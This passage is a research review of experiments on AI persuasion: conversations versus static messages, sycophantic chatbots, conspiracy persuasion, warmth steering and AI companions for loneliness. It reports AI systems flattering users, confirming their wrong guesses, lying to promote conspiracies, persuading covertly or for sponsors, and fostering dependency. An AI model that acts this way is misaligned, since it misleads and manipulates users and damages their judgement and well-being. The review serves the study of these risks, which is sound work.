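Only the version without facts differed credibly from the standard one. When the model could not use evidence, it used stories, analogies and appeals to think of those affected, such as the victims of 9/11. It built as much rapport as it did with evidence, but made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. This experiment had no untreated group, but if belief would have fallen by 1.4 points anyway, as it did in the second experiment's control group, removing the facts left only about a quarter of the original effect.

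Friendliness and turn-taking were therefore not enough to shift these beliefs. They may still contribute, because the experiment could have missed differences smaller than 6 or 7 points between versions. The instruction also removed several things at once, including specific facts, citations and logical argument, so the researchers can't tell which mattered most.

The second experiment tested the effect of conversation itself, with 903 participants and the newer GPT-5.2. One group had the full dialogue, another received a single message that addressed their particular theory and reasons, and the control group chatted about something else. Relative to the control group, the dialogue reduced belief by 13.1 points and the single message by 10.3. The message therefore had an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect (interval 58% to 101%), which is equivalent to a live-to-static ratio of 1.27 (interval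 0.99 to 1.72).

Among people who started on the "true" side of the scale, 23.1% ended on the "false" side after a dialogue, 16.8% after a message and 1.5% in the control group. Counting everyone who dropped out as unchanged lowers the ratio slightly, to 1.22. Dialogue probably adds something to the effect, but the message alone produced most of it. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out either no benefit from dialogue or a benefit as large as the one in the political experiments.

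A model can use the same methods to spread conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models argued for or against theories that 3,996 Americans were unsure about. When the researchers allowed the models to lie, arguing for a theory substantially raised belief in it, and arguing against it substantially lowered belief. People rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against it. Instructing the AI to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the theory, and later corrections could reverse the increase in belief.

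This is more encouraging than the simulations of sycophantic chatbots, in which a bot limited to true facts could still lead users to a false belief. The difference may be due to the subject, since few true facts make a faked moon landing look likely, but a chatbot can find plenty of accurate statements about poor sleep and memory to frighten someone who is already worried.

### Whether dose and tailoring explain the disagreement

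The table sets the experiments side by side.

| Study | Participants | Fixed version | Difference in dose | Live-to-static ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o | 29,560 in the whole experiment | Generic 200-word message | Conversations averaged 7 turns and 9 minutes across the experiments | 1.41 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4.5 | 19,812 in the whole experiment | Generic 200-word message | As above | 1.52 |
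| Chan and colleagues | 200 | Form with the same false details | Chatbot added praise and further false details | 2.4 |
| Costello and colleagues | 903 | Message tailored to the person's theory | Several replies instead of one | 1.27 |
| Sehgal and colleagues, stool test | 915 | Message tailored to age, gender and other details | 3 more minutes in the chat | 1.07 |
| Argyle and colleagues | 3,681 in two experiments | Generic or tailored message | Six turns instead of one message | Close to 1 |
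| Walter | 847 | List of ten arguments | Chat covered about four of the ten | No untreated group |
| Alavi and colleagues | 43 | Essay with the same facts | Chat could last up to 25 minutes | No untreated group |

The experiments disagree less than they seem to, because the smaller ones could not reliably have detected the advantage that the largest one found. The fixed messages used by Argyle and colleagues moved people by roughly 3 points. If conversation had been 41% to 52% more effective, it would have added 1.2 to 1.6 points. Their experiments could reliably detect only differences above about 1.5 points, so they might well have missed a benefit of that size. An advantage of about a third would also be compatible with the dialogue about conspiracy theories and the cancer trial. It would be harder to reconcile with Walter's experiment, in which the text did slightly better.

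The amount of material people received helps to explain that exception. Readers in Walter's experiment were shown all ten arguments, although only half of these opposed their own view. The typical chat covered four of the ten, plus one that was not on the list. The fixed text therefore gave people more material than the chat did, whereas usually the chat gives more. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the conversation gave people more material and had the larger effect.

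A rough calculation from their data suggests that the number of factual claims probably explains only part of the gap. Across different styles of prompt, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, a conversation would need nearly ten more claims than the message to produce a gap of 2.94 points, but the average conversation contained only 5.6 claims. That average is an imperfect guide to the particular conversations that the researchers compared with messages, because some models made far more claims when told to rely on facts, and one version of GPT-4o averaged over 25.

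The figure of 0.30 also comes from comparing prompts that differed in other ways, and the benefit of extra claims may level off. When Costello and colleagues asked for shorter replies, the number of claims fell by a third with no detectable loss of effect. In Walter's chats, people who received more arguments moved less towards the middle. But the chatbot may have given more arguments to people who weren't changing their minds, so this correlation doesn't establish that the extra arguments backfired.

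Time is a less satisfactory explanation. In the cancer trial, people spent an average of three minutes longer with the chatbot than with the message, with no clear gain. It is also hard to decide what counts as a fair comparison. People in the political experiments could leave after two turns and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average. If a chatbot holds people's attention longer than a text does, matching the time removes one of the ways it affects them. Researchers should match the time if they want to know what a contingent reply does. To find out what happens when people switch from articles to chatbots, they should let participants stay as long as they like and report how long that was.

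Tailoring seems to matter less than people often fear, at least in politics. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving the model information about the user added 0.43 points, a small fraction of the difference between a conversation and a static message. Argyle and colleagues found no clear difference between generic and tailored messages. The researchers chose the topics in both tests, so even the generic messages addressed the relevant issue.

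Beliefs about conspiracies are more individual. Someone who thinks that the moon landing was faked because of how the flag moved will get little from an essay on vaccines. The single message in that experiment answered the person's own reasons, and it was nearly as effective as the dialogue. Adding a group that received a good generic rebuttal of the same theory would show how much the tailoring contributed. Without that group, the experiment shows only that tailoring and facts together can produce most of the dialogue's effect.

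Apart from dose and tailoring, a conversation with an AI differs from a fixed text in that the AI responds to what the user says and the user takes an active part. A yoked control, in which people read a conversation between an AI and someone who shares their belief, would help separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the content. No experiment of this kind appears to have been published. The closest designs use other fixed material, such as the information cards in Google DeepMind's study of manipulation. The advantage of about 40% to 50% in the political experiments is therefore better treated as the effect of a whole conversation than as the effect of getting a reply.

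### AI and human persuaders

Human conversation is also responsive, so comparing it with AI conversation tests what the AI adds beyond responsiveness. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations, without telling participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included champion debaters and professional political canvassers, who had to type every message during the conversation and could not paste in prepared text. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, the AI moved opinions by about 5 points more than these experts did and was nearly three times as effective at raising money for charity.

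The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers slowed it down to human speed, limited its messages to human length and coached the experts. Much of the AI's strength in these conversations therefore seems to come from how much it can write in the time available. A chatbot can answer each objection with as much evidence as a leaflet holds, whereas a skilled canvasser needs a minute to type two sentences and a leaflet can't answer objections at all. This supports the idea that dose and responsiveness work together, in which case there may be no single answer to how much each contributes separately.

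It also suggests why conversation did not help much in some of the other experiments. The main advantage of chat is that it can deliver more information than a page of text, but it doesn't always do so. In Walter's study, the chatbot made a median of five arguments and the human persuaders made three, while the readers got ten.

Tadepalli also describes a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies in which AI and human persuaders were about equally effective on average. Results varied widely, and much of the variation depended on the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. Comparing different studies gives weaker evidence than comparing randomly assigned groups within one study, because the studies that used conversations may also have used newer models.

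### Whether influence builds up

A chatbot might have only a slight advantage over a text in one sitting but a much larger one over months of use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this in a field experiment with 3,160 people (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). For eight weeks, one group had access to a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary chatbot and then a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to change their mind.

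Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers measured this effect at the end of the study, when it was probably still fresh, and some of it would fade. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), a chatbot's effect on attitudes to immigration fell from 0.363 to 0.206 scale points over five weeks, leaving 57% of it. Even if only two-fifths of the open conversation's effect lasted, as in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, it would still be about 8 points, compared with 1 for the covert campaign.

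Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger, because they assign people to conversations that few would choose to have. Their result fits Tadepalli's observation that there is little sign of AI persuasion succeeding outside experiments. The ratios in the table above, such as 1.5, likewise apply to people who have agreed to talk about the subject. They don't measure how many people would do so on their own, or how many would have read the article.

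The experiment is weaker evidence on whether the effects of repeated exposure build up, since exposure depended on how often an economic policy came up in ordinary use. Someone who used the chatbot for recipes and emails may have seen the argument once or never. A small effect after eight weeks could mean that repetition adds little, or that there was hardly any repetition. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare people assigned to discuss the policy once, five times or twenty times.

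Hiding the intent to persuade may also weaken an argument, even when people see plenty of it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), chatbots tried to get people to pick sponsored products. About 61% of people did so when the chatbot could persuade freely, but only 41% did when it was told to hide that it was persuading. When the products were labelled as sponsored and people were warned beforehand, the figure was 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant difference from 61%.

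Warnings may work better in politics than on conspiracy theories. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced political persuasion. The corresponding test on conspiracy theories found no clear reduction, but it could have missed a moderate one. Whether a chatbot discloses its aim is separate from how forcefully it argues, though a covert chatbot has to hold back its arguments to stay hidden and a labeled one does not.

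These results apply best to subjects that people seldom raise and on which the chatbot contradicts them. The sleepless woman brings up her memory herself every night, and a sycophantic chatbot would agree with her fear instead of arguing against a settled opinion. Eight weeks of that could have a very different effect from eight weeks of unwanted remarks about economic policy.

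## Experiments that change how an AI responds

Other researchers have had every participant chat with an AI and varied how it responded to them, such as whether it agreed or how warmly it replied. These experiments test the feedback loop more directly than comparisons of a chat with a text do, but most have no group that reads a fixed text.

### Examples that fit the user's own guess

Chandra and colleagues simulated how an agreeable chatbot could mislead an ideal reasoner. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths reach a similar conclusion by a different argument and then test it on people. In their model, a user has seen a first piece of evidence, d₀, and gives each possible explanation, h, a probability p(h | d₀). She picks one explanation, h*, with probability p(h* | d₀), tells it to the chatbot and asks for more evidence.

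An impartial chatbot ignores h* and draws its examples from the world as it is. After n examples, the logarithm of her belief in each explanation is, apart from a constant,

log p(h | d₀) + Σ log p(dᵢ | h)

The better an explanation predicts an example, the less that example lowers its sum. If the true explanation is among those she is considering, it eventually has the highest sum.

A sycophantic chatbot instead draws the examples she would expect to see if h* were true. If she takes them for independent evidence, her belief after the next example, averaged over the guesses she might have made and the examples she might have received, is

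E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

On average, users learn nothing, because the examples turn up exactly as often as users already expected. But each user becomes more certain of one explanation. Suppose everyone starts out 60% confident in one wrong explanation and 10% confident in the right one. After enough rounds, about 60% of users will be nearly certain of that wrong explanation, and about 10% will be nearly certain of the right one.

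To test the argument, Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. They told 557 people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule. The rule was only that all three numbers are even, though a natural guess is that they go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. After each of the first two rounds, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave them another set of numbers.

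The researchers varied how the chatbot chose those numbers. If someone guessed "up by two", a confirming chatbot might offer 8-10-12 and a disconfirming one 2-8-14. A third chatbot used a fixed list of random even numbers regardless of the guess, and the default chatbot was told only to run the game.

| Source of the new numbers | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list, ignoring the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
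| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth version praised participants' thinking enthusiastically but had no instructions about which numbers to choose, and 11.8% of its users found the rule.

The results are clear for confidence but more mixed for discovery. Even among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming chatbot and fell by 15.8 with the disconfirming one. The fivefold gap in discovery between the fixed list and the default chatbot (95% interval 13 to 34 percentage points) comes from an exploratory comparison. In the planned comparisons, the confirming chatbot did not lead to significantly fewer discoveries than the disconfirming one (p = 0.14), and the default chatbot's shortfall against the disconfirming one was only narrowly significant (p = 0.04,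 one-sided).

Batista and Griffiths also report that the default and confirming chatbots had statistically equivalent effects. However, they counted differences of up to 11.9 percentage points in how often users discovered the rule as equivalent, so rates of 17% and 6% would have qualified.

Drop-out was also higher in the fixed-list group, where 16.1% of people gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. People may have left out of frustration with numbers that kept contradicting their guesses. This difference could have exaggerated the results but is unlikely to have produced them, because average confidence would still fall by about 48 points if all the missing people were counted as unchanged.

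The fixed list is the closest these experiments come to a static control, but it also gave people better evidence. A set like 14-2-8 rules out both "up by two" and "increasing even numbers", whereas 2-8-14 rules out only the first. This probably explains why the list worked better than a chatbot that deliberately contradicted people. A yoked control would have shown each participant the numbers the chatbot chose for someone else. If most people start by guessing "up by two", those numbers would also fit the second person's guess, and a printed list of them might mislead people almost as much as the chatbot did.

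### Taking the user's side

Political opinions and personal quarrels are harder to study because there is no hidden rule to find. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The chatbot either had no special instructions, affirmed the person's view or questioned it, while a control group chatted about cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, using the newer GPT-5 and the topics of abortion, immigration and healthcare.

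Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbot also raised people's opinion of their own intelligence and empathy. Participants considered the sycophantic chatbot unbiased and the disagreeable one highly biased.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, separated two things that sycophantic chatbots do. Some versions gave facts for or against the person's view, while others only validated or disagreed. The more extreme attitudes came mainly from one-sided facts, and people's enjoyment of the chat came mainly from validation. This fits with Costello and colleagues, who found that an AI without facts changed few minds about conspiracy theories. A chatbot that stopped flattering its users could therefore become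 less pleasant to talk to but still make their existing views more extreme.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined how AI responds to conflicts between people. The researchers first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. A 2025 preprint of the same title had already reported two of these experiments.

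In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of these conflicts and read a single reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", or as the reverse. The table shows the difference the supportive version made on seven-point scales. Repair means apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour.

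| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The effect also appeared in the messages participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. A warm, human style made no difference to these judgements. Whether participants thought the reply came from a person or an AI also made no difference, although they trusted the AI less.

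The size of the effect is hard to interpret because Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group. Some of the gap may come from the critical chatbot, which was instructed to condemn whatever the person had done. The researchers explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval, so a neutral chatbot would not have solved the problem. A group that thought about the conflict for ten minutes without a chatbot would have shown whether the supportive chatbot made people more stubborn than they already were. The sample for the live chat was also selective. The researchers turned away 881 of the 1,713 people recruited because nothing very similar to any of the four example conflicts had happened to them.

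### Sycophantic advice compared with no advice

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included a group that did not chat, and found much less alarming results. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either chose straight away or discussed the decision with a standard chatbot or a more sycophantic one before choosing.

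The standard chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It made 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and flattered people in all 30 tasks. Even so, chatting with it left people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had not chatted. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed about the experiment had predicted that it would drive people further apart. The more sycophantic version weakened this moderating effect, so flattery did have some influence, but even that version did not polarise people significantly compared with no chat.

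The likely reason is that the chatbot also told people things they had not considered. In tasks with a correct answer, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, so a biased chatbot that mentions some counterarguments can still be better than none. In the number puzzle, by contrast, the chatbot controlled all the new evidence, and a user with a wrong guess might never see an example that contradicted that guess.

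Conlon and Schwardmann also point out that standard models had no effect on attitudes in the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues. Only models instructed to agree or disagree shifted them. Ordinary chatbots may therefore do less harm in a single conversation than the most striking results suggest. But people had no personal history with these investment problems, and they discussed each one only once. Someone who is furious with her brother, or frightened about her memory, has more reason to focus on the supportive arguments and ignore the rest.

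### Warmth at five strengths

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly an AI behaved as if it wanted a relationship with the user. They used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activity to shift its behaviour in a chosen direction. A multiplier, λ, sets the strength of the shift. At λ = 1, the model joked, simulated emotion and claimed to have had personal experiences. At λ = 0 it behaved as usual, and at λ = −1 it was cold and formal.

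The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths. For four weeks, participants talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday, either about personal and emotional topics or about British politics. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered the final questions a month later.

Most effects rose and then fell as the model was made warmer. People found the model most engaging, and became most attached to it, at a moderate warmth of about λ = 0.5, while the warmest version put some of them off. By the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, so making current models somewhat warmer could strengthen attachment.

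In the first session, people rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4, as people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. They never found the warm versions more helpful. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Sadness at the end of conversations increased over the month, more steeply with the warm versions, and people who had used those versions were also 5.8 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in the future.

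Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern with dependency, in which people want something more while liking it less. About 23% of participants showed this pattern. The researchers estimate that one extra person would show it for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also emotional. However, the increase in sadness came mostly in the last week, when everyone knew the conversations were about to stop, so some of it may have been ordinary regret at their ending.

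At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds of doing so were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single one. This comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the daily or the single-conversation study.

Warmth improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, by 2.5 points out of 100, but did not improve their well-being over the month. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out any sizeable average benefit or harm. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (0.06 standard deviations), but no worse than people who had talked to the AI once. The difference may therefore reflect a slight benefit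 from the political conversations rather than harm from the emotional ones.

### What people prefer and what training rewards

In the experiments on quarrels, people rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to return to the AI that had given them. Many described that AI as objective or fair. This preference matters because developers train models on people's ratings, and a rater who mistakes agreement for fairness will reward sycophancy even when trying to reward honesty.

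However, Conlon and Schwardmann found that people considered the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one. This is compatible with the results of Rathje and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues, because those studies compared agreement with opposition, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared moderate with heavy sycophancy. People seem to like moderate flattery, much as they like moderate warmth.

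It also matters when developers ask for ratings. A rating after the first conversation would have shown the warm models' 11-point advantage but missed its decline and the growing attachment. Evidence on industry trends is mixed. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour had risen by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the sycophancy of 54 models and found no clear trend over time.

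### Biases that pass through an AI to other people

Researchers can also test the slow loop through training on a small scale. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed groups of 12 faces to 50 people, displaying each group for half a second, and asked whether it looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it chose "sad" for 65% of new groups.

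The program exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When the faces poorly predict people's answers, a program can improve its predictions by giving the more common answer more often. In a check with random answers, 53% of them "sad", the program learned to output "sad" every time. With almost perfectly accurate answers and the same small bias, it did not exaggerate the bias.

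Another 50 people judged new faces, then saw the program's answer and could change their own. The share of "sad" first answers rose from 50% before the program was introduced to 61% in the last of six blocks. When people saw the answers of other humans instead, their judgements did not become more biased.

Part of the difference came from what people believed about the source. When participants disagreed with an answer they thought came from an AI, they changed their own about 32% of the time, whether an AI or a human had produced it. When they thought it came from a person, they changed their own 17% of the time if an AI had produced it and 11% if a human had. But in the experiments on quarrels, the label did not change how much the reply influenced people. People may defer to an AI on quick visual judgements but feel competent to assess moral advice themselves.

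Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but they tested only one cycle, from people to a program and then to other people. They did not train a second program on the more biased answers to see whether the bias kept growing. The program also gave the same answer about a set of faces whatever the participant had said, so its replies did not depend on the participant's. The experiment shows how an AI can spread a bias across a population, which is a different process from a chatbot adapting its replies to one user's beliefs.

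### Whether the replies have to be live

Most of these experiments show that what an AI says, including its agreement, can influence people. They give much less evidence on whether it has to respond live. In the quarrel experiments, people who read one fixed reply showed a larger effect than people who had a conversation. This doesn't show that reading is more powerful, because the readers were judging an imagined conflict they knew only from a few paragraphs, while the people in conversation were discussing their own. Those people had probably already made up their minds to some extent, and they could remember details the AI hadn't been given.

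The political experiments traced the change in attitudes mainly to one-sided facts. A writer who knew only which side the reader was on could put such facts in a leaflet, which would be tailored but give no contingent replies. Glickman and Sharot also found an effect from static images. They showed people pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which depicted white men. Afterwards, participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

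Kirk and colleagues came closest to varying contingency on its own, by giving some models access to the user's earlier conversations and withholding it from others. People noticed the difference, but it had little effect on liking, attachment or well-being. Those whose model had no memory still found the warm versions more personalised than the cold ones. People's sense that an AI is responding to them personally may therefore depend more on its manner than on the information it has about them. The results are reassuring about the effect of stored memory on attachment, but the study did not test whether memory helps to entrench a false belief.

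None of these studies included a group that read a single letter, written by the same sycophantic model in response to the user's opening message. If a letter agreeing that her memory was failing worried the sleepless woman as much as a chat did, the agreement would be the problem, and live replies would add little. If a feedback loop is at work, the difference between the chat's effect and the letter's should grow with each exchange. The experiments also didn't compare shorter conversations with longer ones, and their conversations were brief compared with those in a delusional spiral.

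The month-long study provides some evidence that repetition matters. Daily conversations with a warm model increased people's interest in AI companionship and their belief that AI can be conscious, whereas a single conversation had no clear effect on either. But the people who had a single conversation answered these questions a month later, while the daily users had only just finished, so a single conversation might have had an effect that faded.

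### Accurate replies

Learning from an AI's answers can also make people more accurate. In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot had 120 people estimate what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. After each estimate, participants saw the answer of an algorithm that was always correct, one that was usually far too high, or one that made random errors. The accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Participants gave each estimate before seeing the algorithm's answer, so they had become better at the task rather than copying. Another 50 people who worked only with the accurate algorithm improved by 3.6 points on average, and the improvement grew with practice.

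In the number puzzle, participants who saw a fixed list also benefited from evidence that did not depend on their guesses. More of them found the rule, and most of those who missed it rightly became less sure that they had found it. But participants who saw the fixed list were also the most likely to leave before the end. Similarly, people rated the disagreeable political chatbot as biased, although it made them less extreme. A company that judged its chatbot by completed conversations or satisfaction scores might therefore remove the behaviour that was correcting its users.

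Asking users which AI influenced them would not solve this problem. In the dot experiment, people said the accurate algorithm had affected them more than the biased one, but both had changed their judgements by about the same amount.

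## Companionship from media figures and chatbots, including trials lasting weeks

In the month-long experiment with warm and cold chatbots, people could grow more attached to a chatbot while their well-being stayed the same. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl had already described attachment to someone who can't return it in a 1956 article about "intimacy at a distance". Radio and television hosts spoke to their audience as if to a friend, and some viewers came to feel that they knew the hosts. Horton and Wohl called these bonds parasocial relationships. Viewers could stop watching but could not change how the host behaved towards them.

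AI companions are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, and they behave differently towards each user. If responsiveness matters for companionship, talking to one might relieve loneliness more than watching a favourite programme does, but it might also make people more dependent.

### Bonds with media figures

Researchers distinguish parasocial interaction, the feeling of being in conversation with a performer while the programme lasts, from the parasocial relationship that continues afterwards (*Harvesting easter eggs*). *Characterising the Influence of Parasocial Experience on the Media Figures' Audiences* (Li, Wang and Tan, 2026) reviewed 59 studies published between 2019 and 2024. Of these, 42 examined relationships, 20 examined interactions, and only one examined parasocial attachment, a particularly intense form of the bond.

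Questionnaires for these bonds are often adapted from ones about friends and partners. In *People perceive parasocial relationships to be effective at fulfilling emotional needs*, Lotun, Lamarche and colleagues (2024) asked 1,688 YouTube viewers about someone close to them, an acquaintance, a YouTube creator they felt they knew well and one they hardly knew. Viewers rated how well each person met emotional needs, such as cheering them up when they were sad. They also rated how close they felt to each person and how responsive that person was, such as whether the person saw the "real" them.

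Favourite creators scored below close friends and family on every measure. Viewers felt closer to them than to acquaintances, and said they met emotional needs better. Favourite creators and acquaintances scored about the same on responsiveness, although a recorded video can't respond to the person watching it. People can evidently feel understood by someone who isn't responding to them, just as the men who watched virtual reality films felt flirted with by people who had never seen them.

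Ten YouTube creators had recruited these viewers, which probably biased the results in favour of creators. But the pattern was the same among 501 British and American adults recruited independently, some of whom rated celebrities or fictional characters. Of the 1,087 people screened for that second survey, 52% had at least one strong bond of this kind.

These beliefs about what media figures can do for people don't establish that watching a favourite creator relieves anything. Lotun and colleagues cite other research in which watching a favourite television show reduced loneliness. Surveys also link loneliness to stronger bonds with media figures, and *Physical activity and adolescents' parasocial relationships with virtual idols* reports this link in teenagers. *Adaptation of Parasocial Relationships in Social Media Scale* explains a similar result with the compensation hypothesis, which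 holds that people turn to media figures when their other relationships leave needs unmet. But a survey can't rule out the reverse, that time with media figures leaves people lonelier.

The death of a celebrity or a fictional character can cause real grief, but Lotun and colleagues point out that people can still rewatch old episodes. They argue that a media figure is in some ways a more dependable source of comfort than a friend, because it cannot reject or betray them.

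### When the figure answers

A chatbot can try to respond to the details of one user's bad day, which a television presenter cannot do for an individual viewer. It can ask what happened and, if it has stored memory, bring up the answer a week later. Parts of Horton and Wohl's description therefore don't apply to chatbots, because the user influences what the companion says next and the system holds information about the user.

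"Parasocial" still fits in another sense, because care isn't mutual even though the conversation is. A friend may need a lift to the airport or some comfort, whereas a chatbot doesn't depend on its user's help. This difference matters in one of the trials below.

A bond with a chatbot is also less secure, because a company can change the chatbot overnight. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), a business school's summary of a talk by the marketing researcher Julian De Freitas, gives the example of apps that removed erotic role-play. Some users may feel that they have lost a companion, and they can't go back to the earlier version as a grieving fan can go back to old television episodes.

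Knowing that the partner is a machine seems to limit closeness. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised studies with 492 people, based on a procedure for making strangers feel close quickly. In emotionally engaging conversations, the AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when the researchers had labelled it as human. Text can therefore create closeness without a human author, but users of a companion app normally know that a machine wrote it.

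### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot, a person or YouTube

The shortest experiments have the most encouraging results for chatbots. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes chatting with a friendly chatbot, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube videos of their choice, or doing nothing. Another group chatted with the same chatbot but were told it was a person. Before and after, everyone rated how lonely they felt at that moment on a scale that runs to 100.

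| Activity | People | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatbot believed to be a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

De Freitas and colleagues concluded that the chatbot relieved loneliness as well as a person did, and better than YouTube. They based the second claim on loneliness falling significantly after the chatbot, while the fall after YouTube narrowly missed significance (p = 0.064). That doesn't show that the two falls differ, and Lin made the same mistake with the bowling date. The falls differ by 3.7 points, and the published test results imply a 95% interval of about −1 to 8 points for that difference, so YouTube might have been just as good.

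The comparison with a person is even less precise. The true difference could be nearly 7 points in either direction, which is as large as the whole effect.

Compared with doing nothing, the chatbot had an effect of 11.7 points and YouTube had an effect of 8.0, a live-to-static ratio of about 1.5 (interval 0.9 to 3.0). This ratio is close to the one in the political experiments but much less certain. It also depends on an unusual control group, since few people spend 15 minutes alone with their thoughts and no phone. The videos also differed from the chat in content.

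The researchers excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited for failing comprehension checks, mostly because of one confusing question, but the main results held when they included them. The row for people who believed the chatbot was human needs more caution. Most people who were told it was human did not believe it, and the researchers excluded them, so the 32 who remained were no longer a random group.

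A later experiment with 1,381 people tested which qualities of the chatbot helped. Everyone chatted with GPT-4, but its instructions varied. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, and a formal assistant that could discuss anything reduced it by 2.1. A third version, which would only help with arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar, left loneliness unchanged. People felt more "heard" by the companion (71 out of 100) than by the assistant (25).

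Live replies therefore had little effect without warmth, whereas the effect of the conspiracy dialogues depended more on facts than on friendliness. Here too, no group received a single caring letter instead of a chat, so it is unclear whether the warmth has to come through conversation.

### What happens between chats

De Freitas and colleagues also had people chat with a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. The 314 who completed all seven days were on average 5.9 points less lonely after their chats than before them. A control group of 362 people reported their loneliness once a day without chatting.

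Loneliness fell by about a point a day in both groups over the week, so that decline can't be attributed to the chatbot. Chatbot users averaged 36.6 before a chat, while the control group averaged 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth. People who had talked to the companion the day before therefore seem to have been about as lonely as people who had no companion. Chatting did relieve loneliness each day, but there is little sign that the relief lasted until the next day.

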